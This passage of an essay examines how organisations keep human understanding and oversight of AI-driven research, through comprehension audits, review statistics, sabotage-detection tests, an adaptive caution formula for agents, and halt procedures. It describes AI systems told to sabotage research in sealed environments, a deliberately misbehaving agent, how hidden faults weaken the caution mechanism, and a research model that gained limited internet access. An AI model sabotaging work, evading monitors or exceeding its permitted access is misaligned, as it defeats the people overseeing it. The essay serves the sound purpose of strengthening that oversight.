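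Barrett and colleagues would test whether the decision-maker can trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if some of the evidence weakened, raise plausible objections, and say how the case would have to change in response. The decision-maker would also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they would have to learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

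The register lets people admit ignorance without giving up their role, which seems realistic. However, someone may need the missing knowledge to tell whether the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but they haven't yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for each role, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer must be able to find errors in output that looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. A doctor, for example, should be able to list the possible diagnoses and spot contradictions in a patient's chart, but wouldn't have to make every diagnosis without AI. The hospital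 would test these skills without AI, for instance with charts that contain planted errors.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly when people's understanding falls below a threshold. While the AI works well, its help hides what people have forgotten, and they find out only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the experiments on attention and skill show only that people get worse, not that they do so suddenly. Lin and colleagues also don't say how many planted errors a doctor must find, so each institution would have to set its own pass mark. If its people can't reach that mark, the institution should redesign the work, limit what the AI does alone, or move responsibility to a team that can.

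### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure with consequences. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The procedure works like this:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge follow the company's work and choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lot of new code with few review comments.
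2. They study the code, results and records before telling the contributors, and prepare their questions.
3. They call the contributors to an oral examination at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use software to find and display their work, but can't use AI to analyse it or produce answers.
4. They grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass with required improvements, or a failure. The contributors can appeal.
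5. After a failure, the company pauses development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the contributors have fixed the problem and the auditors have verified this.

The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results |
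| Limited | What happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does |

The limited tier exists because nobody in the industry can fully explain how these models work. For the other subjects, at least one contributor must be able to answer each important question, though different people can answer different questions. If a team keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The company may not discipline individuals for what an audit finds.

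An invented example shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team's program tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that end early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The team fails the audit because an unfinished run could be chosen as the best model, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

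In another invented case, an engineer wrongly discards an odd result but passes because they can explain what happened and what remains unknown. Bodkin and colleagues want to separate lack of understanding from poor judgement, so a pass doesn't show that the work is right. A team could perfectly understand a misleading safety test and still trust it, and auditors trained in the same field might trust it too.

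The number of random audits limits what they can detect. If a share p of contributions would fail, and failures are independent, n audits find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to about 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, but auditors have to use the warning signs to find rarer gaps. No AI company has yet tried the procedure.

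### More code and fewer comments

One of the warning signs is already visible in public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

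People still reviewed nearly 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as before. But they wrote fewer comments for each line:

| Reviewed changes | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no sign of AI use | 1.82 |
| June 2026, signs of AI use | 1.44 |

Much of this decline comes from longer changes, which left reviewers' comments covering much more code. The same data imply that the average reviewed change without signs of AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1.

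The share of changes reviewed by a human fell most for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to about a fifth in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the share was still 44% in June 2026, so part of the drop comes from new repositories entering the data.

The researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so the rows without signs of AI probably include some AI-written code. By the end, 17% of submitted changes had such traces. Comments may also have declined because the code had improved or because AI reviewers had already found the faults. Open-source projects may differ from AI companies' private work. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline in comments as a reason to look more closely, which seems right.

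### Testing oversight with known faults

An organisation can also measure how often its oversight catches sabotage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose telling an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's systems. The AI might spoil an experiment or hide a weakness in code. The company then calculates the share of these attempts that its oversight detects, overall and for each kind of task.

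The result covers people and automatic monitors together, so the score could be high even if the people noticed nothing. The company could repeat the test with the monitors switched off. It could also adapt the procedure that *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out for checking AI judgement in science. Testers insert one known error into work with a verified answer, then compare responses to a neutral request with responses to an explicit request to look for errors. If human reviewers found the error only when asked to look, they would know enough to find it but not be in the habit of checking.

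Sabotage that an AI system carries out on request may not resemble what it would do unprompted, and a sealed copy can differ from the real systems. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to track defects in real AI-generated work. For each defect, a company would record how serious it was, what kind of review the work had received, and how long the defect took to discover.

A company that sends its riskiest work to its most careful reviewers could misread these records. That work might contain more defects than the rest even if careful review helps a great deal. Assigning some work to careful review at random would give a fairer comparison. The records also leave out defects that nobody has found, so a company that finds few of its defects looks better than it is.

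### Acting before anyone understands

Some work will go ahead before anyone understands it well, and organisations can set rules that limit the damage if it goes wrong. Overman and Bayati propose a way to adjust an agent's caution. The agent gives each possible action a score U for its usefulness. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as asking a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score each action. A penalty Δ adds up how much each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

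U − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. Suppose an agent that maintains a program has three options:

| Action | U | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a large part of the program | 10 | 4 |
| Correct one line | 6 | 1 |
| Ask a person | 0 | 0 |

If λ is 1, the rewrite scores 6 and the correction 5, so the agent rewrites the program. If λ is 2, the rewrite scores 2 and the correction 4, so the agent makes the correction. If λ is 7, both changes score below zero and the agent asks a person.

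The system updates λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the organisation will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. If η is 1 and α is 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The agent then needs 19 harmless actions to regain the freedom it lost through one harmful action.

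Overman and Bayati prove that if enough caution makes the agent safe, the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target α, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misbehaving, and the rate of violations closely matched the target.

The overseers don't have to understand the agent's plan, but somebody has to notice the harm, because a hidden fault counts as a harmless action and makes the agent less cautious. The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harm. Harm in one action out of 20 may be acceptable for minor coding mistakes, but not for decisions that could each cause a disaster.

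When mistakes would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, an organisation can limit agents to steps that people can undo. An agent rewriting the hospital's booking software could move old records to an archive and let a person decide whether to delete them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to predict which resources a change will affect and how to reverse it, before they see the answer. It also recommends permanently requiring human approval for some kinds of action. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping a list of what agents may do with and without approval, which would let an outsider see when a company removes an approval requirement.

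A step can become harder to undo over time. Bodkin and colleagues warn that if a flaw in research code affects a trained model, the company may have to retrain the model, and that the flaw may go undetected.

The power to stop work is a last resort. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. In 35 seconds, ten thousand agents, the number in the Navier–Stokes run, would still do about 97 agent-hours of work.

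The delay before somebody orders the system to stop may matter more than the time it then takes to stop. A company could measure that delay in unannounced drills, timing from when a planted fault appears to when somebody gives the order. The drills would also show whether the person on duty felt free to stop expensive work without asking a superior.

### Cost, speed, rehearsal and rivals

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from company staff, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. An AI company can easily manage that. Staff would spend more time before the audits, keeping up with all the work that auditors might choose to examine. If agents produce three times as much code, people have to study three times as much or let the agents do less.

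Companies may need less routine review if they choose agents whose mistakes are easier to find. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. For GPT-5.4 to qualify for a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of its answers, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Over 10,000 cases, choosing Sonnet 5 would mean 960 fewer reviews.

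Audits would also slow research down, sometimes for no benefit. Alpöge, who hadn't mastered large parts of the Riemann proof, might well have failed one, even though the proof was correct. Requiring people to understand work makes less sense when a proof checker can confirm the result. The case for audits is much stronger for training code and safety experiments, which have no comparable checker. An audit is meant to slow down a company that has been working faster than its people can follow.

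Contributors might study hard just before the examination or memorise explanations written by AI. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and protecting people from punishment gives them less reason to try, but some will still succeed. Last-minute study has some value, because someone who learns the code for the examination can later help to repair it. But it makes the audited work an unrepresentative sample, so the results overstate how well people understand the work that nobody examined.

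Competition is the hardest problem, because a company that halts a release after a failed audit may lose customers to one that holds no audits. To avoid this, it may choose lenient auditors, who could go along because they depend on the company for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an outside body supervise the auditors, and they see legal requirements for all leading developers as the strongest remedy. A law in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, but few companies have enough computing power for frontier research of this kind, so a small number of governments could cover most of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing whether the employees understand their work.
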